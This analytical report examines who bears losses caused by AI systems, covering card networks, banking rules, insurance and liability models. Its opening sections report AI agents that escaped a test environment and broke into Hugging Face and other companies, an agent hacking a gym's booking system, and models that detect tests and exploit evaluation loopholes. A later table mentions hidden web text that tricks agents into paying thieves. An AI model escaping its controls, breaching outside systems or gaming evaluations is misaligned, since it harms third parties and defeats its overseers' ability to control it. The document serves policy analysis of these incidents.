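Hugging Face had to investigate at its own expense. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the intruder's code because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The company instead ran a Chinese model on its own servers to review more than 17,000 actions. The cost does not seem to be public. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the monetary harm as limited. The agents also breached a customer of the cloud platform Modal Labs, according to *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026).

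OpenAI used 3 million hours of processor time on its own investigation. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) cites infrastructure experts who valued this at $4 million to $15 million, and adds that the company may just have moved the computing power from its research budget. OpenAI also paused training for two weeks (Fortune, 2026), but neither the investigation nor the pause compensated anyone outside the company.

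### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for developers to build defences with. The $100 million was a bargaining demand, not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by late July, though it published a postmortem on 26 August.

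Delangue said Hugging Face would not take legal action for the time being. In an interview, he seemed to hint that it was too small to fight the leading laboratories in court (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). Hugging Face and OpenAI formed a partnership to repair the damage. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, calls this response rational for a smaller firm that depends on the rest of the industry, and points out that outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI also paid something privately.

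Hugging Face would have had difficulty suing OpenAI anyway. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim recover the cost of investigating a break-in, but only from someone who accessed the computer intentionally, and OpenAI had not meant its models to leave the test. The banks hit by the TJX theft could rely on the card networks' rules, but Hugging Face's only leverage was publicity.

### What the authorities did

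California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena conclude that these laws arguably did not cover the break-in. Three of the four reportable categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials can hardly judge whether an incident meets that test without the details a report would contain.

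State attorneys general therefore turned to older laws. According to Slabe, 15 states demanded records and tighter controls, and Alabama used its consumer-protection laws to subpoena OpenAI on 24 August. California sent its own subpoena in September, received mostly public information and redacted documents, and sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out, and that it broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that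 it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of the agents reached other organisations' employee records, which included names, birth dates and addresses, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The state argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and that misleading the public about its testing was unfair competition. It wants the court to make the company change its practices, give up profits and pay fines of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total about $200,000, probably much less than OpenAI's investigation cost. But California courts can also count each misleading message as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties calculated this way against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh.

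The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any one victim's losses, which helps when the harm is mostly risk. It can also make upstream suppliers pay large sums. In 2019, three former makers of lead paint agreed to pay $305 million towards cleaning up Californian homes after the state's courts found them responsible for a nuisance. However, neither claim would compensate Hugging Face.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A separate lawsuit had already asked a court in September to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls that suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

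Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a model maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

### Negligence, strict liability and criminal liability

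Pusateri was right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the break-in and disclosed three intrusions into outside systems, and later a fourth. Meta made a similar disclosure in August, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

These disclosures make a negligence claim easier for the next victim. The law professor Ryan Calo said in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI could cite the lack of precedent if sued, but that later defendants could not, since it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that such an event was foreseeable. A claimant would still have to show what careful testing looks like while the industry's norms are unsettled. Delangue told Forlini that watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

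The answer under Hand's formula is less obvious than that remark suggests. The formula weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm a firm could expect, rather than the harm that occurred, and agents able to break into Hugging Face might have broken into a hospital. That makes the case against OpenAI much stronger than it would be if a court counted only what Hugging Face lost, since constant monitoring of billions of log entries might well cost more than that.

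Under *strict liability*, a victim would not need to prove any of this. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals, whose owners pay for injuries however careful they were. Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to accept strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Strict liability alone would not have changed the outcome at Hugging Face, because a firm that does not sue collects nothing under either rule.

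Weil also notes that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had done the hacking. Mihailis Diamantis, a legal scholar, would close that gap by treating an AI's conduct as that of the company that controls and benefits from it.

*Criminal liability* is harder to establish, since in Calo's view a company would have to be at least reckless. Slabe proposes a new offence, modelled on a British one for companies that fail to prevent fraud:

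1. The prosecution proves that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold.
2. It proves that the company developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.
3. The company escapes conviction if it proves that it took reasonable precautions.

This is presumed fault, much as in Article 13 of eIDAS. It would also cover tests on unreleased models, which the EU's new Product Liability Directive would barely cover. The weak point is the threshold, because if lawmakers set it by money lost, the Hugging Face break-in might fall below it. That break-in arguably fell outside the state reporting laws too.

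Some proposals fit this case better than others. The AI LEAD Act does not list companies among those who may sue, so Hugging Face might have no claim under it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House, would require incident reports and independent audits. These would reveal more about such events but would not settle who pays for them. The framework that Sam Altman has suggested for autonomous cyberattacks at least covers this kind of event.

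### How card networks recognise an agent

Agents that spend money raise an older question, because American law has dealt with people who use somebody else's card since 1970. An online shop first has to know that it is dealing with a customer's agent and not a thief's software. Visa introduced a method for this in October 2025:

1. Visa approves an agent and lists its public key in a directory.
2. When the agent visits a shop's website, it signs its request with the matching private key. The signature covers the time and the site, so a thief cannot copy it and use it elsewhere.
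3. The shop checks the signature against the directory and lets the agent through.
4. At the checkout, the agent passes on the payment details that the shop needs.

Mastercard's system, announced in April 2025, gives an approved agent a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within limits the customer has set. Visa uses substitute numbers too. A number stolen from the agent is therefore of little use.

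Visa in effect acts as both certificate authority and browser vendor, because it vouches for the agent and keeps the list. Unlike web certificate authorities, it has contracts with the banks on both sides of each payment. But a signature shows only which agent placed the order, not whether the agent understood what the customer wanted.

The networks kept their ordinary dispute rules when they launched these systems. Under those rules, the outcome depends on whether the cardholder authorised the payment and whether the shop delivered what was ordered. If an agent orders running shoes in the wrong size and they arrive, both conditions are probably met. The cardholder can return the shoes if the shop allows it, but has no good ground for a chargeback.

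Liability is harder to settle when an agent overspends. American law treats the use of a credit card as unauthorised only if the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama court held the cardholder liable because he had handed over the card voluntarily. A bank could make the same argument against a customer whose agent ignored a budget. The customer's best reply would be that the bank or the network had recorded the limit and should have blocked the payment.

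### JPMorgan's warning and Regulation E

Some agents bypass the card networks and log in to the customer's bank account with the customer's password. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from doing this (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). He also warned that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers who give agents access, according to a summary of his remarks republished by 24/7 Wall St. (*Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers*, 2026). By late November, Citi and Bank of America were giving customers similar warnings (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026).

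A bank's warning cannot by itself make customers liable for losses caused by their AI agents, because the statute behind Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, forbids banks to make customers sign away its protections. The warning still matters because Regulation E already leaves much of this loss with the customer. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if it is made by someone to whom the customer "furnished" the means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, the customer is fully liable when such a person exceeds the authority they were given.

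Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank password and asks it to pay an $80 electricity bill. On Monday the agent sends $800 to the wrong company. On Tuesday she tells the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers, but on Wednesday it sends another $500. The bank bears the $500 loss, and she bears the $800 loss unless the company returns the money. If a thief had guessed her password and taken the $800, she would have lost at most $50, provided she reported it promptly.

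The drafters had relatives and colleagues in mind, and the regulation's word "person" does not fit software well. The poor fit may not help the customer. If the agent is only her tool, she made the transfer herself, and if its operator is the person she trusted, the exception applies.

The table shows who probably bears the loss under American rules.

| What goes wrong | Agent uses the customer's bank password | Agent pays by credit card |
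|---|---|---|
| It orders the wrong item and the shop delivers it | Customer | Customer, unless the shop takes it back |
| It spends more than the customer allowed | Customer, until the bank learns that the agent has lost permission | Probably the customer, unless a recorded limit should have blocked the payment |
| A thief steals the login or card details from the agent's operator | Bank, above the customer's usual share | Merchant or issuer |
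| Text hidden on a web page tricks it into paying a thief | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The last row may matter most, because criminals can plant such text on any page an agent reads. The customer gave access to the agent, not the thief, and Regulation E protects people whom a thief has tricked into revealing a password, but a bank would answer that in this case the thief never had the password.

The agent's operator appears in the table only as the place where a theft happened. Regulation E may still cover some operators, because it applies to a company that issues its own means of access to a customer's account without an agreement with the bank. Whether an agent's app counts as a means of access seems to be untested.

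It is also unclear how often AI agents mishandle money. Axios reported in October that some had apparently exceeded customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). JPMorgan's decision to block some of these services suggests that it considers it unsafe to rely on the exception. The bank may also prefer customers to use its own app.

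### Exclusions and specialist insurance

Older business insurance policies often did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered it. Some insurers now exclude it. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Exclusions like Berkley's matter more to a firm whose agent loses clients' money, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses.

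In 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one model maker that causes thousands of losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 1,000 firms, and each firm has a 1% chance of claiming the full amount in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $25 million. If all the firms use the same model and claims arise only from a flaw that affects them all, the average is still $10 million, but each year the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion and a 99% chance of paying nothing.

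Specialist insurers have started to fill the gap in cover for AI. The Canadian company Armilla began selling policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a system first, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse than expected. If a chatbot was expected to give wrong answers 5% of the time, that error rate would not lead to a claim, but a rise to 15% might. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties its cover to its own security standard. Testers try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or take harmful actions, and safer agents cost less to insure.

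These conditions address Shavell's point that insurance weakens a firm's incentive to take care unless the insurer can see how careful the firm is. They also give the insurer grounds to cancel the policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack, because the firm had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor login on all its systems. The firm agreed to give up the policy. A deployer that tells its insurer that a person approves every payment, and then lets the agent run overnight, could lose its cover in the same way.

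The largest model makers are difficult to insure. Press reports in 2025 put OpenAI's cover for AI risks at up to $300 million, although one source thought the figure was much lower. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Liability cover would also not have compensated Hugging Face unless OpenAI had accepted or lost a claim.

### Who has borne the losses

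When laboratories' models broke into other companies during tests, the victims paid for their own clean-up and the laboratories paid for their own investigations. There is no public record of payments between them. Replit's customer bore the disruption, and Replit refunded some fees. In an Australian case that Axios describes, a man's agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a full class, and another member lost their place. Customers who gave agents their bank passwords bear the losses from the agents' mistakes until they tell the bank to stop allowing the agents' transactions. When an agent places a wrong order by card, the customer bears the loss, or the shop does if it accepts a return.

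## Testing which allocation rules could work for AI model supply chains

Card networks can handle purchases by AI agents under their existing dispute rules because the customer, the shop and both banks already belong to one system. Most other AI losses happen outside any such system, so a rule copied from cards or certificates may not work there. It depends on whether AI shares the features that made the rule work.

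### Five conditions

The history of cards, certificates and trust services points to five such features:

1. Losses happen often, have a money value and leave a trail. Issuers could find the shop where all the defrauded customers had paid, but Gmail users in Iran could hardly prove that anyone had read their mail.
2. The rule names a control that someone can check. A shop either has a working chip terminal or it does not.
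3. The upstream firm can pay. Heartland could, while DigiNotar had almost nothing for its victims.
4. The rule-maker has contracts with the firms at both ends. Visa could collect money from a merchant's bank and hand it to a cardholder's bank.
5. The victim belongs to the system, as a cardholder does. Otherwise the firms may settle accounts with each other while the injured person gets nothing.

A rule that compensates nobody can work without proof of loss or a provider able to pay damages. Browser vendors punished Symantec although no victim had proved a loss, and Symantec's ability to pay damages made no difference.

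The table applies the conditions to three kinds of AI product. A hosted model runs on its maker's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone.

| Condition | Hosted models | Open-weight models | Agents that pay by card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, measurable, traceable losses | Partly, because the maker can keep logs | Rarely, because only the deployer has logs | Mostly, because each payment has an amount and a payee |
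| A control someone can check | Yes for access limits and logging, no for general behaviour | Only the deployer's own safeguards | Yes for spending limits and signed requests |
| Upstream firm able to pay | The largest makers, for ordinary losses | Often nobody, if the model was free | Banks yes, start-ups that run agents perhaps not |
| Rule-maker with contracts at both ends | None for the whole chain | None | The card network |
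| Victim inside the system | Bank customers yes, job applicants no | As for hosted models | Cardholders yes |

Harm from hosted models is the hardest to measure. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that no system yet tracks AI harms, so every count is a minimum. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert converts to 630,000 people a week. Such harm may be frequent, but it is harder to price than the loss from a forged card, and nobody can say how much of it the chatbot caused.

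Checking a model's behaviour is also getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Passing a safety test therefore gives weaker assurance than having a payment terminal that reads chips. An inspector can still verify that a provider keeps logs, or that an assistant cannot make payments without approval.

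Even working out who supplies whom is difficult. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents for *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, but they warn that private deals are missing. A rule that passes losses up the chain to suppliers would require them to disclose more than they do now.

Open-weight models fail more of the conditions. Their makers cannot see how people use them or withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded, and often have no paying customers. But a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers and sells access to it has logs, revenue and a contract, so a rule could treat it much like the maker of a hosted model.

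Agents that pay by card come closest to meeting all five conditions. For agents that do other things, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that each agent's actions be linked to a person or company. They admit that agent IDs are useful only if others recognise them, but tools that let a person step in or undo an agent's action help even if few firms adopt them. An undo function could reverse a mistaken booking roughly as a chargeback reverses a payment, but it could not undo the leak of a confidential file.

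### One loss and two controls

An invented example shows how different rules change what firms do. A bank, the deployer, uses a hosted model in its customer-service assistant. Each year there is a 10% chance of a failure that costs 1,000 units, so the expected loss is 100. The provider can spend 10 on a control that halves the chance of failure. The deployer can spend 10 on a check that cuts the remaining chance by 30%.

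| Controls in place | Chance of a loss | Expected loss | Spending | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Deployer's only | 7% | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Provider's only | 5% | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Both | 3.5% | 35 | 20 | 55 |

Using both is cheapest overall. We assume for now that each firm minimises its own cost, that the firms decide at the same time, and that neither pays the other to act.

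If only the deployer is liable, it spends 10 to save 30. The provider would save nothing by acting, so the total is 80.

If only the provider is liable, it spends 10 to save 50, and the deployer does nothing. The total is 60.

Under an equal split, the provider's control saves it 25, or 17.5 if the deployer also runs its check. Both savings exceed the control's cost of 10, so the provider adopts it. That leaves an expected loss of 50, which the deployer's check would reduce by 15. The deployer would save only half of that, 7.5, less than the check's cost of 10, so it doesn't run the check. The total, including the 10 spent on the control, is again 60.

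A chip-style liability shift makes the deployer pay for losses when the provider has its control and the deployer lacks the check. The provider pays for all other losses. If the provider installs its control, the deployer installs the check, because the check costs 10 and going without it means an expected loss of 50. The provider then pays 10 for its control and 35 in expected losses, a total of 45. If the provider did nothing, the deployer would have no liability and no reason to act, and the provider would face the full expected loss of 100. Both firms therefore act, and their combined cost is 55.

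The shift could also leave the remaining loss with the deployer when both firms have done their part. Both would still act, but the deployer would bear 45 and the provider 10. A rule-maker can therefore decide who pays for unavoidable losses on other grounds, such as which firm can better afford them.

### What a contract cap does

Now suppose that only the provider is liable but its contract caps what it owes at 150. Without the control, it expects to pay 15 (10% of 150). With the control, it expects to pay 17.5 (7.5 in damages plus 10 for the control), so it saves money by not adopting it. The control saves the provider money only if the cap is above 200.

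If the deployer bears the other 850 of each loss, it installs its check and the total is 80. If the bank's customers bear it, neither firm acts and the total is 100. If a unit is worth $1,000, the cap is $150,000 on a $1 million loss, about what a customer paying $12,500 a month would get under a cap of 12 months' fees.

The example understates the provider's incentive to take precautions because it charges the whole cost of the control to one customer, but better safety training can protect every customer at once. If the same 10 units protected two banks like this one, the provider would save 15 even with the cap. Caps therefore most discourage precautions that help only one customer, such as testing the model on that bank's loan products.

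### Fees that absorb liability, and weak rules that backfire

The two firms could also bargain. A deployer that bears all the losses should be willing to pay up to 35 more for a model with the provider's control, which costs only 10. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a provider that negotiates a fee with each of several competing firms. The firms pay for accidents, but the provider still invests in safety because a safer model earns higher fees. When a regulator splits the existing liability between the provider and the firms, neither side's investment or profit changes, because the provider raises its fees to cover its new share.

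This is the best argument that allocation within the chain matters little. It assumes that the parties negotiate and that buyers can recognise a safer model, and neither is true of a start-up that accepts standard terms online. Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little, because its work benefits every customer but it captures only part of that value in separate negotiations with them. The analysis covers frequent, small errors, not catastrophes. Its result probably fits large negotiated contracts best.

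In Tsoy's analysis, adding new liability, rather than dividing existing liability, makes safety work more valuable but also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces the money at stake in being safe. Overall, firms invest more in safety if they can prevent most accidents, and possibly less if they cannot.

A rule can also lower safety by letting one firm rely on another's duty. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a model maker that brings a product to some level of safety and a specialist that then makes it safer. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its contribution. The firms share revenue, which grows with the final level of safety.

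With all the constants set to 1 and revenue split equally, the model maker brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the model maker, to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the current level. The specialist must now meet this minimum even if the model maker invests nothing, so the model maker stops investing. Safety falls to 0.49, the model maker's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist barely breaks even.

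The fall is tiny in that case, but by the same arithmetic, a floor of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter, and the model maker again does nothing. A floor below 0.375 has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist alone will backfire whenever the two firms share revenue. Setting floors for both firms can benefit both. If the model maker must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25, because each can count on the other to do its part.

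Tsoy does not find this backfiring and attributes Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. No one has tested either theory on real AI firms, and both focus more on safety floors than on damages. Still, the mechanism is easy to imagine in practice, since providers' standard terms already instruct customers to check a model's output themselves. A lawmaker who puts duties on deployers has good reason to put some on providers as well.

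### Refunding the victim first

Under this rule the deployer refunds the customer and then claims the money back from the provider. A bank customer who lost money through a chatbot's mistake would not have to find out whether the bank, an integrator or the model maker was at fault. The rule would also make deployers more careful. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that deployers check AI output too little when they bear only a fraction of the harm, and that each firm's checking also benefits others by creating tools and precedents.

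A refund alone does not make the provider careful. In the 1,000-unit example, the total is 60 if the deployer can recover the full loss from the provider and 80 if it has no right to recover. The total is also 80 if recovery is capped at 150, because the deployer then bears most of the loss and the provider has too little at stake. British banks can recover half of a scam refund under a regulator's rule, but a deployer can rely only on its contract. The refund rule therefore needs to include a right of recourse that standard terms cannot cap at a year's fees.

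A refund rule also needs a loss that resembles a payment. Giving back €700 is simple, but there is no obvious refund for a job applicant whom a tool ranked last, or for a customer who took a chatbot's advice and chose the wrong mortgage. Customers could also blame the chatbot for decisions they would have made anyway. Refunds are therefore most practical for unauthorised or mistaken transactions, while an outside body could handle complaints about advice.

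### A liability shift

The shift gave the lowest cost in the example, and it is cheap to run because a dispute turns on whether each side had its control. An AI version could work like this for a hosted model that can use tools:

1. The provider offers a setting that blocks certain actions, such as payments above a limit, until a person approves them.
2. If it offers no such setting, it bears the resulting losses.
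3. If it offers one and the deployer leaves it off, the deployer bears them.
4. If both have done their part, the rule assigns the remaining losses in advance.

Microsoft already covers customers against copyright claims only if they have put its required safeguards in place, so a similar rule exists for one kind of loss.

When an AI agent shops with a card, the network could record the customer's spending limit. If the issuer failed to store the limit, the issuer would pay for overspending. If the agent's operator failed to pass it on, the operator would pay, but only if the network had brought operators into its rulebook, as it did with acquirers.

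It is hard to find controls worth naming. Chips in payment cards stopped one specific crime, but thieves could still use stolen card numbers online. A spending limit will not stop an agent from buying the wrong thing for less than the limit, and no setting prevents a model from inventing a fact. Naming a control too early might also lead firms to install it and do nothing more. Whoever writes the list of controls also gains power. If the largest model makers wrote it, they could name mostly controls for their customers to install, which is the lopsided arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warn about.

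### Presumed fault for certified providers

Suppose the deployer has its check in place and claimants can prove carelessness only one time in ten without a presumption of fault. A provider that skips its control expects to pay a tenth of 70, or 7, which is less than the 10 the control costs. If the court presumes fault and the provider cannot rebut it, skipping the control would cost the provider 70, so it buys the control. As long as the deployer bears the losses that a careful provider does not have to pay, both firms take their precautions and the total is 55.

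Caps weaken this rule, like other fault-based rules, less than they weaken strict liability. With a cap of 150, the careless provider expects to pay 10.5, still slightly more than the control costs.

The closest proposal to this in American law comes from *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability but would ease the burden of proof. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by urging a teenage user to commit suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had taken care. Neither version depends on certification.

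Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some purely financial harm. Under American negligence law, if a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no claim against anybody. Courts could fill that gap by asking whether the agent's conduct would have been a crime or an intentional wrong if a person had done it. This would help victims of an agent's fraud more than people who merely got bad advice.

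The objection to treating certification as proof of care is that nobody has settled what careful AI development looks like. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that lawyers have long struggled to define a standard of care even for ordinary software. Certification would help only if the audit tested the right things, and DigiNotar held a valid certificate when hackers broke in. If courts accept certification as proof of care, providers have little reason to do more than pass the audit.

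Sources also disagree about how liability affects record-keeping. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for new dangers, because whatever they find can be used in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible firm's exposure. Both could be right, because presumed fault encourages firms to record known checks by punishing those that cannot show their procedures, but open-ended research into what might go wrong could still produce damaging evidence. Rules that protect or require such research would have to come from outside the liability system.

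### Compulsory insurance and pooled funds

A provider with only 150 in assets behaves like one with a cap of 150. Compulsory cover for the full 1,000 would give it an incentive to adopt the control, but only if the insurer could see whether the control was in place. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be 50 with the control and 100 without, so spending 10 on the control would save 50.

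Law professor Weil wants the required insurance cover to grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. That avoids the weakness of Spain's fixed minimum for trust providers. It also gives insurers a veto, since a developer that cannot buy cover cannot operate. That may be desirable when it stops a reckless laboratory, but it could also keep out a careful newcomer with no claims history.

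Compulsory insurance looks more workable for deployers and integrators than for the few companies that supply widely used models, because one flaw in a shared model can cause thousands of claims at once.

A pooled fund can pay victims who cannot say which firm harmed them. The American vaccine programme, for example, uses a tax on each dose to compensate people for certain injuries, and claimants need not prove fault. Hilbert sees vaccine, environmental and financial rules as precedents for closing gaps in AI liability. A fund might be the only source of compensation for someone harmed by an open-weight model that an unknown person ran.

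A fund is a poor deterrent. If ten similar providers pay equal contributions, a control that costs one provider 10 still reduces expected losses by 50, but saves that provider only 5. To strengthen the incentive, contributions would have to vary with each firm's safety record, which brings back the problem of measuring it. The fund would also need a list of the harms it covers, which is harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a vaccine because the model has far more possible side effects. A fund therefore works best as a supplement, for victims whom the other rules miss.

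### Removal from distribution

A provider can lose sales if a distributor removes it. Suppose a provider earns 500 from customers it reaches through one distributor, which will remove the provider if it finds the control missing. The provider will spend 10 on the control if the chance of discovery is more than 2%. This penalty applies even to a small provider that is too poor to pay damages.

The idea suits payment agents best. If Visa removes an agent's key from its directory, shops that check the directory will stop recognising that agent. Chan and colleagues suggest a broader version in which a certification system warns people and other agents not to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, much as browsers warn users about unencrypted websites.

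Hosted models have no equivalent of the browser. Leading model makers sell directly to customers, so a cloud marketplace that dropped one would close only one of its sales routes. Cen and colleagues note that many organisations have several roles at once, such as cloud companies that also train models. A marketplace that drops a model might therefore be removing a rival, and one that keeps a model might be protecting a company it has invested in. Mozilla, which sells no certificates, has no obvious counterpart among them.

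Replacing a model is also harder than replacing a certificate, because a bank that changes its model has to test its assistant again and may find it works less well. Google's treatment of Entrust suggests a milder penalty, in which existing customers keep the product but the provider cannot sign up new ones. For open-weight models, a hosting site can delete its own files but not the copies users have already downloaded.

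Finally, removal requires evidence that outsiders can see. AI has no equivalent of the public certificate logs, and a model's mistakes usually appear only in private conversations. Compulsory incident reports would provide some of this evidence, but a provider that expects every report to lead to removal would have the same reason to stay silent that DigiNotar had.

### A fixed split

Britain's equal split of scam refunds is quick because banks don't have to argue about fault. In the 1,000-unit example, an equal split gave a total of 60, but that result assumes the two firms decide at the same time. Model makers usually decide first, and in Varian's analysis, deciding first can let them free-ride on deployers.

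Under an equal split, a provider that buys its control pays 10 plus half of 50, or 35. If it does nothing, the deployer finds its own check worthwhile, and the provider pays half of 70, also 35. The provider is therefore indifferent, and would skip the control if it cost 11. The table shows the total cost for other shares.

| Provider's share of the loss | Total if both decide at once | Total if the provider decides first |
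|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80 | 80 |
| 30% | 55 | 55 |
| 40% | 60 | 80 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 or 80 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 |

A fixed split can match the liability shift, but only if the provider's share is between about 29% and 33%. A regulator could hardly find that range without knowing what both controls cost and how well they work. Raising the provider's share from 30% to 40% makes the outcome worse, which few lawmakers would expect. The exact figures are specific to this example, but Shavell's point about divided losses applies to any fixed split.

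Courts could set the shares case by case instead. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the American law of component suppliers that protected DuPont. It proposes five factors:

- the relative expertise of the firms
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which the deployer used the system
- whether a supplier should have foreseen that use and its risks
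- how far each firm took part in the outcome that caused the harm.

In the bank example, the factors would point towards the bank for a wrong answer about its own loan terms, and towards the provider if its model tended to invent quotations in every customer's product.

Hilbert offers a similar method based on how people build AI systems. It traces decisions from the choice of training objective, through training, deployment and the user's request, to monitoring after release. Each party's responsibility depends on how specific its decisions were and what it could foresee. Hilbert acknowledges that the method does not settle how much each firm should owe when many build one system.

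Both methods are fairer than a formula but much more expensive to apply, and hiring experts to divide a €200 loss would not be worthwhile. A fixed split makes sense for small, frequent losses covered by one industry's rulebook, where reducing the cost of disputes matters more than perfect incentives. The factors make sense for a death or a large business loss.

### Strict liability for frontier developers

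Weil's main proposal goes further than any of the six rules and targets the developers of the most advanced models. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares their work to blasting with dynamite, which already carries strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes they cause.

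Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability would also make developers consider whether to release a model at all, a decision that courts may not examine in a negligence case.

Ramakrishnan objects that a general rule would cover too much. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a digital wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for that theft. A rule limited to dangerous capabilities would exclude this case, but the developer would still pay for every misuse of those capabilities without capturing their benefits to others. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps attackers but may help defenders more.

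Negligence suits also expose a company's internal decisions, because the claimant has to look for evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear harm to their reputation more than having to pay damages.

The most serious objection concerns catastrophes, the proposals' main focus. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. The disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the less harmful release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. A negligence rule might give it one, because the safer choice could let it escape liability altogether.

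The example shows that strict liability fails to control the size of a disaster, though it still gives the developer some incentive to make one less likely. A developer worth $500 billion that cut the risk of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5% would save $2.5 billion in expected losses, half of what society would save. The Future of Life Institute says that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb" such a failure. That is a good reason to look upstream for someone to pay, but the developer could not absorb it either.

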